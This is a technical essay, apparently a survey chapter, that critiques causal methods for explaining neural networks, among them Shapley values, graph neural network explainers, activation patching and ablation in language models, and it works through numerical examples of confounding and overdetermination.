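Even when the assumption that inputs do not affect one another holds for the program, it is false in the world for many data sets. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, consider a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In the world, status affects education, and both affect the job. In an ordinary network, changing the status input does not change the other two inputs, so status has no indirect effect on the predicted income.

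Their solution is to add connections between the inputs, following a causal graph that the user supplies, and to learn their strengths during training. Suppose the network learns that education is 0.5 times status, and that its output is 2 times status plus 3 times education. Raising status by one unit then has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 1.5 through education. The distinction is useful for fairness, since an auditor may object to a direct effect of status on predicted income but accept an indirect one through education.

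Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. That is true in this linear example, but it fails when inputs interact. If the output is status *times* education, and education equals status, then raising status from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the direct effect, with education held at 0, and the indirect effect, with status held at 0, are both zero.

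The larger drawback is a stronger assumption. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow hidden common causes of the inputs but rule out arrows between the inputs, whereas Reddy and colleagues add those arrows and rule out hidden common causes. If a hidden common cause does exist, it distorts the learned connection just as it would distort a regression slope. With the numbers from Wright's equation, where the true coefficient was 0.3 and the regression slope 0.7, the added layer would learn about 0.7. The indirect effect through education would then be $3 \cdot 0.7 = 2.1$ instead of 0.9. This is ordinary confounding, and it arises because some of the model's equations now describe people instead of the program.

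### Setting an input when features are correlated

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that, without such added equations, correlation between the inputs does not confound the effect of changing one of them. They distinguish the true feature of an object from the number fed into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can enter a different number without changing the object or the other inputs.

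For example, a storm-forecasting program might receive readings from two barometers, each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The program ignores the second reading and returns the correct probability of a storm given the first, which is 0.73 when that reading is low and 0.17 when it is high. The next table compares days on which a reading happened to be low or high with runs in which someone typed in that value.

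| | Probability of a storm (low / high) | Average output (low / high) |
|---|---|---|
| First reading observed | 0.73 / 0.17 | 0.73 / 0.17 |
| First reading typed in | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.17 |
| Second reading observed | 0.73 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.27 |
| Second reading typed in | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.45 |

The first reading has no effect on storms and a large effect on the forecast. Both are true, because they are effects on different outcomes. The second reading has no effect on either, yet the output is much higher on days when it is low. That difference comes from the air pressure, through the path

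$$\text{second input} \leftarrow \text{pressure} \rightarrow \text{first input} \rightarrow \text{output}$$

Typing in the second reading removes the arrow from pressure to that input, which closes the path. The effect of an input on the *output* is therefore unconfounded, no matter how strongly the features are correlated or what caused the correlation. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the program computes its output from its inputs.

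Janzing and colleagues used this to settle a dispute about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. One starts with no inputs known, adds them one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. The dispute is about what to do with the inputs one has not added yet. A *conditional* expectation draws them from cases that match the known inputs. A *marginal* expectation draws them from all cases:

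$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

Here $T$ is the set of known inputs and $\bar T$ is the rest. The equation means that the marginal expectation is the result of intervening on the inputs in $T$.

On a day when both barometers read low, the program returns 0.73, which is 0.28 above its average of 0.45. With marginal expectations, the first reading gets credit for the whole 0.28. With conditional expectations, it gets 0.19, and the second reading, which the program doesn't use, gets 0.09. The second reading gets credit because it raises the expected output from 0.45 to 0.63 when it comes first in the order. So an input can have a nonzero conditional Shapley value even if the program doesn't use it.

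The paper that introduced SHAP, the standard software for these values, defined them with conditional expectations but approximated these with marginal expectations. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues think this made the values worse, because the marginal expectations were already correct.

They supported this with simulations and smartphone sensor data, using linear models in which an input's contribution is defined as its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this quantity than conditional ones, but for a linear model the marginal Shapley value is that same quantity. The experiments therefore can't persuade anyone who rejects this definition of contribution, which leaves the argument from interventions as the only support for the claim.

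Being able to run the model helps a great deal. Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, define the effect of an input with all other inputs held fixed, which two runs of the model would measure exactly. They instead estimate it from a table of inputs and predictions, assuming there are no hidden common causes, which is useful for someone who has only the records. But if two barometers always agreed, the table could not show which one the program reads. Running the program with readings that disagree would show this.

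### Inputs that never occur

The usual reply to Janzing and colleagues is that a day on which the barometers disagree may be nothing like the days the model learned from. Marginal expectations create many such days because they draw the second reading independently of the first. In the storm example, the readings disagree on 18% of real days but on half of the days created this way.

This can matter enormously. Suppose that the barometers never disagree, and write 1 for a low reading and 0 for a high one. Program A returns $x_1$, and program B returns $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$. They give the same output on every real day. When both readings are low, the credits are:

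| | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Program A, marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Program B, marginal | 5.5 | −5 |
| Either program, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Program B would return 11 if the second barometer alone read high. This matters little to a meteorologist who only runs the programs on real days, but a lot to an engineer worried about a broken sensor. Conditional values don't show this difference between the programs, while marginal values consist largely of it. As Chen and colleagues concluded, the right choice depends on the purpose.

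The objection doesn't show that there is confounding, though. Program B does return 11 on that input, and it does so because the input changed. The measurement is correct, but it may not be what the user wants to know.

Conditional expectations have a separate problem when people read them as facts about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe patients who eat breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. Blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, and on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$:

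$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes and the noise $U$ has a standard deviation of 10. At a measured glucose of 135, the probability of diabetes is over 0.99 for a patient with carbohydrate intake $C = 20$, 0.66 for one with $C = 60$ and 0.003 for one with $C = 100$. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes becomes less likely. The Shapley value of carbohydrates is therefore negative, as if a big breakfast protected against the disease. Glucose is a collider, so conditioning on it makes its two independent causes, carbohydrates and diabetes, dependent.

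Martin and Haufe propose *intervening* on the other features instead of conditioning on them. If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, it no longer carries information about the patient, and the credit for breakfast drops to zero. This method requires a causal graph of the patient, not just the model. It also answers a different question from the one Janzing and colleagues address. A network that computes these probabilities correctly lowers its output when someone raises its carbohydrate input, so a negative credit accurately describes the network but not the disease.

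### Two causal explainers for graphs

Graph networks can be written the same way, with the graph's edges as an additional input. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, write each layer as a function of the edges $E$ and the previous layer's vectors. Substituting each layer into the next gives $Y = f(E, X)$, where $X$ holds the node features, so deleting an edge is an intervention on $E$.

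Their method, NSEG, looks for the subgraph that is most probably both necessary and sufficient for the prediction. If $\xi$ is the event that the network receives this subgraph, $\xi^c$ is the event that it receives something else, and $\hat y$ is the predicted label, the probability of necessity and sufficiency is

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(Y_{\xi^c} \neq \hat y,\; Y_{\xi} = \hat y)$$

This is the probability that the label would appear with the subgraph and would *also* disappear without it. The two separate probabilities don't determine how often both happen in the same case. If the label appears with probability 0.8 in one situation and disappears with probability 0.6 in the other, the overlap can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. NSEG therefore maximises the lower bound

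$$\max\{0,\; P(Y_{\xi^c} \neq \hat y) + P(Y_{\xi} = \hat y) - 1\}$$

The bound is exact if the outcome is monotonic, meaning that the subgraph never removes a label that would have appeared without it. Cai and colleagues don't want to assume this, because it may not hold for some subgraphs in the search.

For a network with fixed weights, the uncertainty arises partly because the formula treats the class probabilities as the chances of a random label. If the label is instead the most probable class, the network either returns $\hat y$ on the explanation or doesn't. The lower bound then equals the PNS in both cases, without any assumption about monotonicity.

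When only edges vary, the bound is the label's probability on the explanation minus its average probability on other subgraphs, or zero if that difference is negative. These probabilities come from ordinary runs of the network on changed graphs. The theory adds a rule for combining the runs, and the rule depends on which other subgraphs one samples.

Cai and colleagues suggest giving all subgraphs equal weight when nothing better is known. But the average over all the *other* subgraphs is then almost the same for every candidate, and the small differences favour candidates that themselves give the label a high probability. The bound therefore ranks subgraphs only by the probability they give the label. This measures sufficiency and is close to what GNNExplainer maximises. In practice, NSEG avoids this because its sampling procedure does not weight subgraphs equally. It starts from the graph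 with the explanation removed and adds noise, so the comparison is much closer to a deletion.

NSEG also searches with fractional edges, which never occur in actual inputs. On Tree-Cycles, a synthetic data set, its explanations covering both edges and features scored perfectly when edges could have any weight between 0 and 1. When the weights were rounded to present or absent, removing the explanation changed the label in only 22% of cases. Rounded explanations did better on a set of molecules, where the edges-only version of NSEG found subgraphs that reproduced the label 99% of the time and whose removal changed it 98% of the time.

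CXGNN relies even less on rerunning the network. Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, present it as the first explainer that measures cause and effect among nodes directly. For each node, CXGNN builds a small causal graph of the node and its neighbours and trains a new set of neural networks as the structural equations. It then picks the node whose trained model gets the highest score and returns the subgraph around that node.

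Neither algorithm includes the GNN that made the prediction. The new networks take random noise as input and learn to predict node labels, and CXGNN intervenes only on these networks. Even if an intervention revealed a genuine cause, the user would not learn from it what the original GNN had used.

On graphs where a tree carries a small house-shaped pattern, CXGNN returned exactly the house in 99.4% of cases, and no competitor exceeded 4%. But in these experiments, CXGNN trains on node labels that are 1 for nodes in the pattern and 0 for all others, so its training data seems to contain the answer it is supposed to find. For two sets of real molecules, Behnam and Wang report match rates of 67% and 75%, using a looser criterion that counts any part of the correct structure as a match if it is at least 60% of the structure's size.

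Deleting a link and rerunning the GNN is more informative than CXGNN about whether the link affected a prediction. Unlike CXGNN, NSEG works by making such runs, and it can help when there are too many subgraphs to try each one.

### Activations inside the network

Confounding does appear inside a network when researchers look for important units by correlation. Consider one input $x$ that feeds two hidden units:

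$$h_1 = 2x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad y = h_1 + 3h_2$$

Over natural inputs, $y$ is always $5x$, so a regression of the output on $h_1$ has a slope of 2.5. In the last equation, however, the effect of $h_1$ is only 1 per unit. The input is a common cause of both hidden units, so the regression slope also includes the effect of $h_2$. Adjusting for the input is impossible because $x$ completely determines $h_1$.

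Activation patching avoids this problem. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores an activation, then runs it on a second input, replaces the same activation with the stored value, and computes the later layers from there. With $x = 4$, the first unit is 8. With $x = 1$, the units are 2 and 1 and the output is 5. Replacing the 2 with 8 in the second run gives an output of $8 + 3 = 11$. The activation and the output both rose by 6, whereas the regression would have predicted that the output would rise by 15. The unit's new equation doesn't contain $x$, so the input can no longer influence the output through that unit.

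Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect among the variables that carry it. Changing the input from 1 to 4 raises the output by 15, of which 6 passes through $h_1$ and 9 through $h_2$. In a deeper network, letting later units recompute after the patch gives the activation's total effect on the output. Holding those units at their old values gives its direct effect. According to Reddy and colleagues, an earlier study used direct and indirect effects to examine gender bias in Transformer language models.

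Patching a unit means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement can change how important the unit appears. Suppose a unit has the value 10 on every input and the next layer subtracts 10. Replacing the unit's value with zero lowers the output by 10, so the unit looks very important. Replacing it with the value from another run changes nothing, because the value is the same on every input. Both results are correct effects, but only the second helps explain why two inputs got different outputs.

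The objection about unrealistic inputs also applies here. In the example above, $h_1$ is always twice $h_2$ on natural inputs, and the patched run with 8 and 1 breaks that pattern. This is harmless in a sum, but the later layers of a deep network may respond to such a combination in a way they never would on natural inputs.

Causal abstraction uses patching to test a hypothesis about the whole computation. The hypothesis consists of a small SCM and a claim about which activations hold each of its variables. For a network that adds three numbers, the hypothesis might be that the network first computes $s = a + b$ and then adds $c$. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 and inserts the activations for $s$ from a run on 4, 5 and 0. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be $9 + 3 = 12$, and any other output counts against it.

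Such a test is only as strict as the rule for locating $s$. If the rule may be any function of a whole layer, then "changing $s$" could mean replacing the entire layer with its state for an input that sums to 12. Every network that adds correctly would pass, including one that never computes $a + b$. A successful patch therefore supports a claim about how the network reaches its answer only if researchers restrict the rule in advance, for example to a few units or one direction in the layer.

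## Does a subgraph explanation contain confounders?

Liu and colleagues base their warning about confounders on a small example. Node 2 has a link to node 1, and node 1 has a link to the target $i$. The explanation subgraph contains this path, and deleting node 2 gives the counterfactual subgraph. Liu and colleagues then argue in four steps that node 2 is not "the cause" of the prediction:

1. The computation graph of a GNN is an SCM, with one equation for each intermediate value.
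2. In this graph, the target's own input $h_i^{(0)}$ affects both the hidden value of node 1, $h_1^{(1)}$, and the output, $h_i^{(2)}$.
3. The target's input therefore confounds the effect of node 2 on the output, because that effect passes through $h_1^{(1)}$.
4. So node 2 is not "the cause" of the output.

They add that there are other confounders, and that one should adjust the effect of the deletion for all of them.

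The computation graph is an SCM, since the network's code supplies the equations. Whether the target's input is a common cause depends on the architecture. If a node's new value is the sum of its neighbours' values, then $h_1^{(1)} = h_2^{(0)} + h_i^{(0)}$ and the output equals $h_1^{(1)}$. The target's input then reaches the output only through node 1, so nothing is confounded. A second route exists only if the network also uses the target's own previous vector, as many GNNs do. Even then, it isn't obvious that a common cause of the *hidden value* and the output distorts the effect of *node 2*.

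### A path of three nodes

Suppose that each node carries a single number, $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_i$, and that each of two layers replaces a node's number with the sum of its own number and its neighbours' numbers. After the first layer,

$$h_1^{(1)} = x_1 + x_2 + x_i, \qquad h_i^{(1)} = x_1 + x_i$$

and the second layer adds these two values to give the output:

$$y = h_1^{(1)} + h_i^{(1)} = 2x_1 + 2x_i + x_2$$

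Raising $x_2$ by 1 raises the output by 1. Raising $h_1^{(1)}$ by 1 while leaving $h_i^{(1)}$ alone also raises the output by 1.

Suppose a researcher can't change anything and has only a log of many runs, in which the three inputs vary independently with variance 1. She regresses the output on $h_1^{(1)}$. Their covariance is $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$ and the variance of $h_1^{(1)}$ is 3, so the slope is $5/3$, although the true effect is 1. The slope is too high because the inputs $x_1$ and $x_i$ are common causes, which affect both $h_1^{(1)}$ and, through $h_i^{(1)}$, the output. Adjusting for $x_i$ alone lowers the slope to 1.5, and adjusting for both gives the correct answer of 1. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that the target's input is a confounder in this graph and that it isn't the only one.

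But it confounds the effect of the hidden value. If the researcher regresses the output on $x_2$ instead, she gets a slope of 1 without any adjustment. No arrow in the computation graph points into $x_2$, so no back-door path starts there. The only way to get from $x_2$ to the target's input is

$$x_2 \rightarrow h_1^{(1)} \leftarrow x_i \rightarrow h_i^{(1)} \rightarrow y$$

and $h_1^{(1)}$ is a collider on this path, which blocks it.

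She can open the path by mistake if she tries to hold the hidden value $h_1^{(1)}$ fixed. The equations imply that $y = 2h_1^{(1)} - x_2$, so regressing $y$ on $h_1^{(1)}$ and $x_2$ gives $x_2$ a slope of −1. The direct effect of $x_2$ is 0, because node 2 reaches the target only through node 1. The slope is negative because, among runs with the same $h_1^{(1)}$, a larger $x_2$ means a smaller $x_1 + x_i$. If she used this regression to split the effect of node 2 into a direct part and a part through node 1, she would report −1 and 2 instead of the correct 0 and 1, though her total would still be right.

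Statisticians call this mediator–outcome confounding, a well-known problem in mediation analysis. It can arise even in a randomised trial, because randomising the treatment doesn't randomise the mediator. Here it distorts the split of node 2's effect into direct and indirect effects, but not the total effect.

### When connected papers resemble each other

Real neighbours don't have independent features. Papers tend to cite papers on the same subject, a tendency known as homophily. Suppose that every pair of inputs on the path has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the three papers share a topic. The researcher's log now gives these slopes:

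| Regression | Independent inputs | Correlation 0.5 | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ on $h_1^{(1)}$ | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 |
| $y$ on $x_2$ | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| $y$ on $x_2$, adjusting for $x_i$ | 1 | 1.67 | 1 |
| $y$ on $x_2$, adjusting for $x_i$ and $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $y$ on $x_2$, adjusting for $h_1^{(1)}$ | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The unadjusted slope on $x_2$ is now three times too large. When $x_2$ is high, $x_1$ and $x_i$ tend to be high too, and the network counts each of those twice. Adjusting for the target's own input, the confounder that Liu and colleagues single out, removes two thirds of the bias. Removing the rest requires adjusting for node 1's input as well.

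The confounding of node 2 in this log comes from the data. The network's equations are the same in both columns, and they don't make any input depend on another. A reader who inspects many explanations could easily conclude by mistake that a certain kind of distant neighbour pushes papers towards a label, because such neighbours usually come with similar papers closer by.

### What changes when someone runs the deletion

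Suppose that in one run $x_i = 1$, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. The hidden value is 6 for node 1 and 3 for the target, and the output is 9. If we delete node 2 and rerun the network, the hidden value of node 1 falls to 3 and the output falls to 6. The output drops by 3, which is what node 2 contributed.

The target's input is 1 in both runs, and $x_1$ is 2 in both, so neither can confound the comparison, even if the three papers share a topic. Liu and colleagues quote the back-door adjustment formula, but a single prediction has only one value of each confounder to average over. The formula therefore reduces to the output for those values, which the second run has already computed, so no further adjustment is needed.

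The same is true of more complicated networks, and of averages over many targets if someone performs the deletion on each target. It isn't true of a comparison between targets that have a neighbour and targets that lack it, because those targets also differ in their other inputs, even if the same network makes all the predictions.

In a non-linear network, the size of the effect can still depend on the target's input. Suppose the final output is $\max(0, y - 5)$, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 4$. If $x_i = 1$, deleting node 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0. If $x_i = 3$, the same deletion lowers it from 5 to 1. The target's input is therefore an effect modifier, which a user would have good reason to want to know about. Adjusting for it wouldn't help her, since each effect is correct for the input at which it was computed.

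So the argument fails at its third step if it is about a deletion that someone has carried out. Its confounder also differs from the one in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which is the distribution shift between full graphs and subgraphs. Yet the conclusion that node 2 isn't "the" cause may well be true. Liu and colleagues require the target to stay in every counterfactual subgraph, so their method can never give the target's own features as the reason. With $x_i = 10$, $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 21, and 20 of that comes from the target, but the method would still give one of the neighbours as the reason. I think this limitation is more serious than the confounding.

 

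### Deleting a node and erasing its features

Removing a neighbour can mean deleting it from the graph or keeping it and setting its features to zero. For node 2 on the path, both operations lower the output by 3. For node 1, in the run with an output of 9, setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output to 5, but deleting the node lowers it to 1 because node 1 also relays other nodes' contributions. Node 1's own feature accounts for 4 of this drop of 8, node 2's for 3, and the target's for the remaining 1, which had travelled to node 1 and back.

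Setting a neighbour to zero and deleting it can have opposite effects when the network averages its messages. Suppose a target has neighbours with the values 3, 2 and 1, and a higher average makes "Theory" more probable, as in the earlier toy network. The average is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Setting the last neighbour to zero lowers the average to 1.67 and the probability to 0.84, so the neighbour seems to support the label. Deleting it raises the average to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92, so it seems to count against the label.

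In general, if $n$ neighbours have the average $m$, removing one with the value $x$ changes the average by

$$\frac{m - x}{n - 1} \text{ (deletion)}, \qquad -\frac{x}{n} \text{ (setting to zero)}$$

Deleting a neighbour removes its message and gives every other neighbour a larger weight. The effect therefore depends on how the neighbour's value compares with the others, and deleting a neighbour with exactly the average value has no effect.

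This may explain the strange result for node 0 in Cora, whose label changed to "Case_Based" when it lost a case-based neighbour. If that neighbour was only weakly typical of its class, it could have diluted the messages from more typical ones. Testing this would require inspecting the network's weights and the other neighbours.

Setting features to zero is also a problem, because zero is a value like any other. In Cora, it means that the paper contains none of the listed words. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, notes that features cannot be removed entirely. It uses the RDT-Fidelity measure, which keeps the features in the explanation and averages the result over possible values of the others.

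As with activation patching, the result of ablating (overwriting) a component of a language model depends on the replacement, which may be zero, an average over a data set or the value on another input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are otherwise alike. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing it with $v$ corresponds to the dose

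$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces the activation with its value on the partner statement. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Replacing the 6 with 4, the midpoint, gives a dose of 0, but replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2. Setting the activation to zero may seem merely to silence the neuron, but here it pushes the activation well below its value for the false statement.

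### When another neighbour sustains the prediction

Some networks take the maximum of the incoming messages instead of their sum or average. Suppose a target has neighbours A, B and C with the values 3, 2.8 and −1, and the network applies the logistic function to the maximum. The probability of "Theory" is then 0.95. An explanation subgraph with the target, A and C gives the same probability, so it is perfectly faithful. Deleting A from this subgraph leaves C as the only neighbour, and the probability falls to 0.27. The counterfactual relevance is 2.7, much higher than in the earlier example with averages.

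In the full graph, however, deleting A leaves B, and the probability is still 0.94. Deleting only B changes nothing. The label flips only when both are deleted. The explanation didn't include B, so a user can't know that B would have sustained the prediction without A. This is called overdetermination, which occurs when an effect has several causes that would each be enough. No common cause is involved, and adjusting for other variables would not reveal B.

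Some attribution rules have the same problem. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) describes a rule for passing credit back through a maximum. For each dimension, the element with the largest value gets all the credit. In the example, A would get all the credit even though B is nearly as large.

A minimal sufficient explanation is a subgraph that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if it lost any part. According to a theorem in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), removing part of a graph can change the prediction only if that part overlaps with every minimal sufficient explanation. A and B are each a minimal sufficient explanation of "Theory", so a removal has to include both to change the prediction. In a large graph with many such explanations, a small removal will often miss at least one.

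There is some evidence that trained GNNs behave like this. A popular synthetic test uses graphs with a planted "house", a square with a triangle on top, and treats the whole house as the correct explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone produced the correct prediction about as reliably as the house. Removing the tip of the roof destroys the triangle but leaves the square, so the prediction might well stay the same. This is an inference, because the shapes were tested on their own and may affect the prediction differently inside a larger graph.

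*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists redundant evidence among several pitfalls in testing GNN explainers. Another is that a network may have a default answer. Suppose it returns class 1 if the graph contains a certain pattern and class 0 otherwise. For a graph in class 0, the reason for the prediction is that the pattern is *missing*. Deleting parts of the graph can't reveal this, because only adding the pattern would change the answer. Liu and colleagues consider only deletions, so their method would have to return some part of the graph as the reason instead.

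### Backup components in language models

Overdetermination is an old problem for the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Removing one throw at a time suggests that neither rock broke the bottle, because it would have broken anyway. David Lewis, who developed the modern version of this theory of causation, held that an effect's dependence on an event is enough to make that event a cause, but is not required.

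Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and a second would have produced it if the first had not. If Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first and breaks it, Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Deleting the first cause therefore does not change the outcome, because the second cause produces it instead.

Many papers report something similar in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer during factual recall made another attention layer contribute more. Researchers had already found "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads across models of several sizes and families. If a head directly adds 2 to the score of a word, removing it should lower the score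 by 2. If the score falls by only 1.2, later components have made up the other 0.8. The paper found such compensation for many heads in later layers, though it was imperfect.

The drop of 1.2 correctly measures the effect of removing the head, but it understates how much the head contributed to the original run. A user can mistake one quantity for the other even though both runs are free of confounding.

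Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything takes over in these cases. They argue that the compensating components were already opposing the removed one in the normal run, so a deletion merely releases them. If a component switches on only after a loss, its contribution should stay flat as the dose first falls below 1 and rise only once enough of the signal is gone. If it was pushing back all along, its contribution should change in proportion to the dose:

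$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

They tested 81 directions (neurons or similar units) in four models on a task of judging statements true or false. The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of those opposed the removed signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses also predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well, which suggests that the release is gradual rather than switch-like, at least for doses between −1 and 1. But the tested directions have weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of opposing to supporting directions may be different elsewhere in the models.

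Backup components show preemption or something like it. Mueller cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated *simultaneous* overdetermination in a large language model. Multiple causes in a network usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) have since looked for redundant connections in GPT-2 Small in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They distinguish three ways connections can combine: an AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER sums them.

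Chen and colleagues combine two kinds of test to tell the gates apart. "Noising" corrupts one connection in a normal run, which reveals AND gates but misses the redundant inputs of an OR gate. "Denoising" restores one connection in a corrupted run, which reveals OR gates but misses AND gates. Either test reveals ADDERs. On a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name, removing one input of a supposed OR gate had little effect, and the inputs of such gates almost always came from components with the same function.

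The weak effect of removing a single connection follows partly from the method, since Chen and colleagues classify a connection as part of an OR gate when noising does not find it. The shared functions are better evidence, because the classification doesn't use them. If the denoising search kept many more connections than the noising search, some ADDERs would be mislabelled as OR gates, so Chen and colleagues match the sizes of the two sets.

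Both tests also make sense for a GNN. A noising test that deletes neighbour A from the full graph misses A's importance because B remains. Starting with neither A nor B and restoring one of them is a denoising test, which shows that either is enough. Mueller likewise recommends both removing active components and activating inactive ones.

### Parts that work together or cancel out

When a prediction needs two neighbours at once, deleting either one makes that neighbour look wholly responsible. Suppose a network returns $\max(0, a + b - 5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of two neighbours, and both are 3. The output is 1, and deleting either neighbour lowers it to 0. The two effects add up to 2, which is twice the output. The output depends on $a$, but it would be misleading to call $a$ the only cause.

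Liu and colleagues discuss a case in which neighbours cancel. Suppose that four neighbours contribute 2, 1, 4 and −4 to a score, for a total of 3, and the network returns "Theory" if the total is positive. Deleting the neighbour that contributes 4 lowers the total to −1 and flips the label, but deleting both the 4 and the −4 leaves it at 3. They regard such a pair as irrelevant to the prediction, and their method favours the first two neighbours, which reproduce the score exactly. A search for the smallest deletion from the full graph that flips the label would choose the neighbour that contributes 4. Both answers describe the network correctly, and the choice depends on whether the user wants a small set of neighbours that reproduces the score or the easiest way to change the label.

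One response is to average a part's contribution over many contexts. Liu and colleagues propose averaging over all subgraphs that contain the part and call the result a Shapley value, but a Shapley value averages over the orders in which parts can be added. If three neighbours are each sufficient for a label, the Shapley value gives each a credit of 1/3, while weighting all subgraphs equally gives each 1/4. Either average would at least give B some credit in the example with the maximum.

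But an average for each neighbour can't distinguish redundancy from cooperation. If a label needs A *or* B, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, and if it needs A *and* B, each also has 1/2. The difference appears when one calculates an interaction for the pair:

$$v(A, B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the label appears with those neighbours present and 0 otherwise. The interaction is −1 when either neighbour alone is enough to produce the label and +1 when both are required. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends this idea to larger groups of nodes. A user who sees a strong negative interaction would know that deleting one node at a time is a poor guide to which nodes matter.

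Reading a computation graph link by link can mislead, even when the graph is a simple chain. Suppose the earlier path, which has an output of 9, is labeled "Theory" whenever the output exceeds 5. Setting node 1's hidden value to 0 lowers the output to 3 and changes the label, so the label depends on that hidden value. The hidden value depends on node 2, since deleting node 2 lowers it from 6 to 3. But deleting node 2 lowers the output only to 6, so the label stays the same.

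Mueller warns that dependence generally isn't transitive in neural networks. If a second variable depends on a first, and a third depends on the second, the third may still not depend on the first. It does if every route from the first to the third passes through the second and the first can give the second any value. On the path, setting $x_2$ to −3 would make node 1's hidden value 0 and flip the label. Deleting node 2 tests only one alternative, so even though the label doesn't flip, node 2 may still be able to affect it.

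### One molecule or a cohort

All these results concern one graph at a time. *CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that effects measured on a single graph are unreliable and that explainers should average over a cohort of similar graphs. In its example, a GNN classifies a molecule as mutagenic. Removing a bond between two carbon atoms has an effect of 0.35 in that molecule, but chemists would expect the molecule's two nitro groups to matter instead. Across the cohort, the average effect is only 0.03 (p = 0.5), so CastX leaves the bond out of the explanation.

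Yu and colleagues conclude that the individual effect was spurious. But a trained GNN normally returns the same output for the same graph, so the 0.35 is not a noisy estimate of 0.03. The 0.35 is an individual-level effect and the 0.03 is a group-level effect, a distinction Jiang and colleagues also make in their survey. If the bond had an effect of 0.35 in one graph out of twelve and none in the others, the average would be 0.03 and both figures would be right. The average is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the network generally relies on such bonds. The user who asked about this molecule needs the 0.35, even if the network's reliance on the bond makes no chemical sense.

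Yu and colleagues create the cohort by randomly adding and removing edges in the original graph while preserving features such as its connectivity. Many of the resulting graphs may be chemically impossible, so the average describes the network's behaviour near this one molecule rather than across real molecules.

Nor does averaging remove as much variation as they suggest. One of their two theoretical claims is that the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ graphs. The other allows the effects to be correlated, with correlation $\rho$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and gives

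$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n - 1}{n}\rho\sigma^2$$

This variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many graphs one adds. With ten graphs and a correlation of 0.5, it is still 55% of its value for a single graph. Edited copies of one molecule probably have correlated effects.

Another weakness of their significance test is that it ignores which two scores came from the same graph. It pools the scores from before and after the deletion, shuffles them, and checks how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. Suppose that four graphs have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and that deleting a bond lowers every score by 0.05. Most random splits give a larger difference, so the test would miss this consistent effect. CastX would then prune the bond, although a high p-value doesn't show that an effect is zero.

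Cohort averages helped slightly in the experiments. Yu and colleagues compared CastX with a version that used individual effects and measured how often parts of the explanation reproduced the network's label. With cohort averages, the overall score rose from 0.93 to 0.95 on molecules, from 0.52 to 0.55 on Reddit discussions and from 0.90 to 0.92 on graphs of objects in photographs. This score measures whether an explanation is sufficient for the label, so it doesn't show which edges caused the prediction. They also ran a "random confounder test", which adds 10% more edges at random. These edges have no common cause with the prediction, so the test measures robustness to noise, not confounding.

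## How leaving variables out hides a common cause

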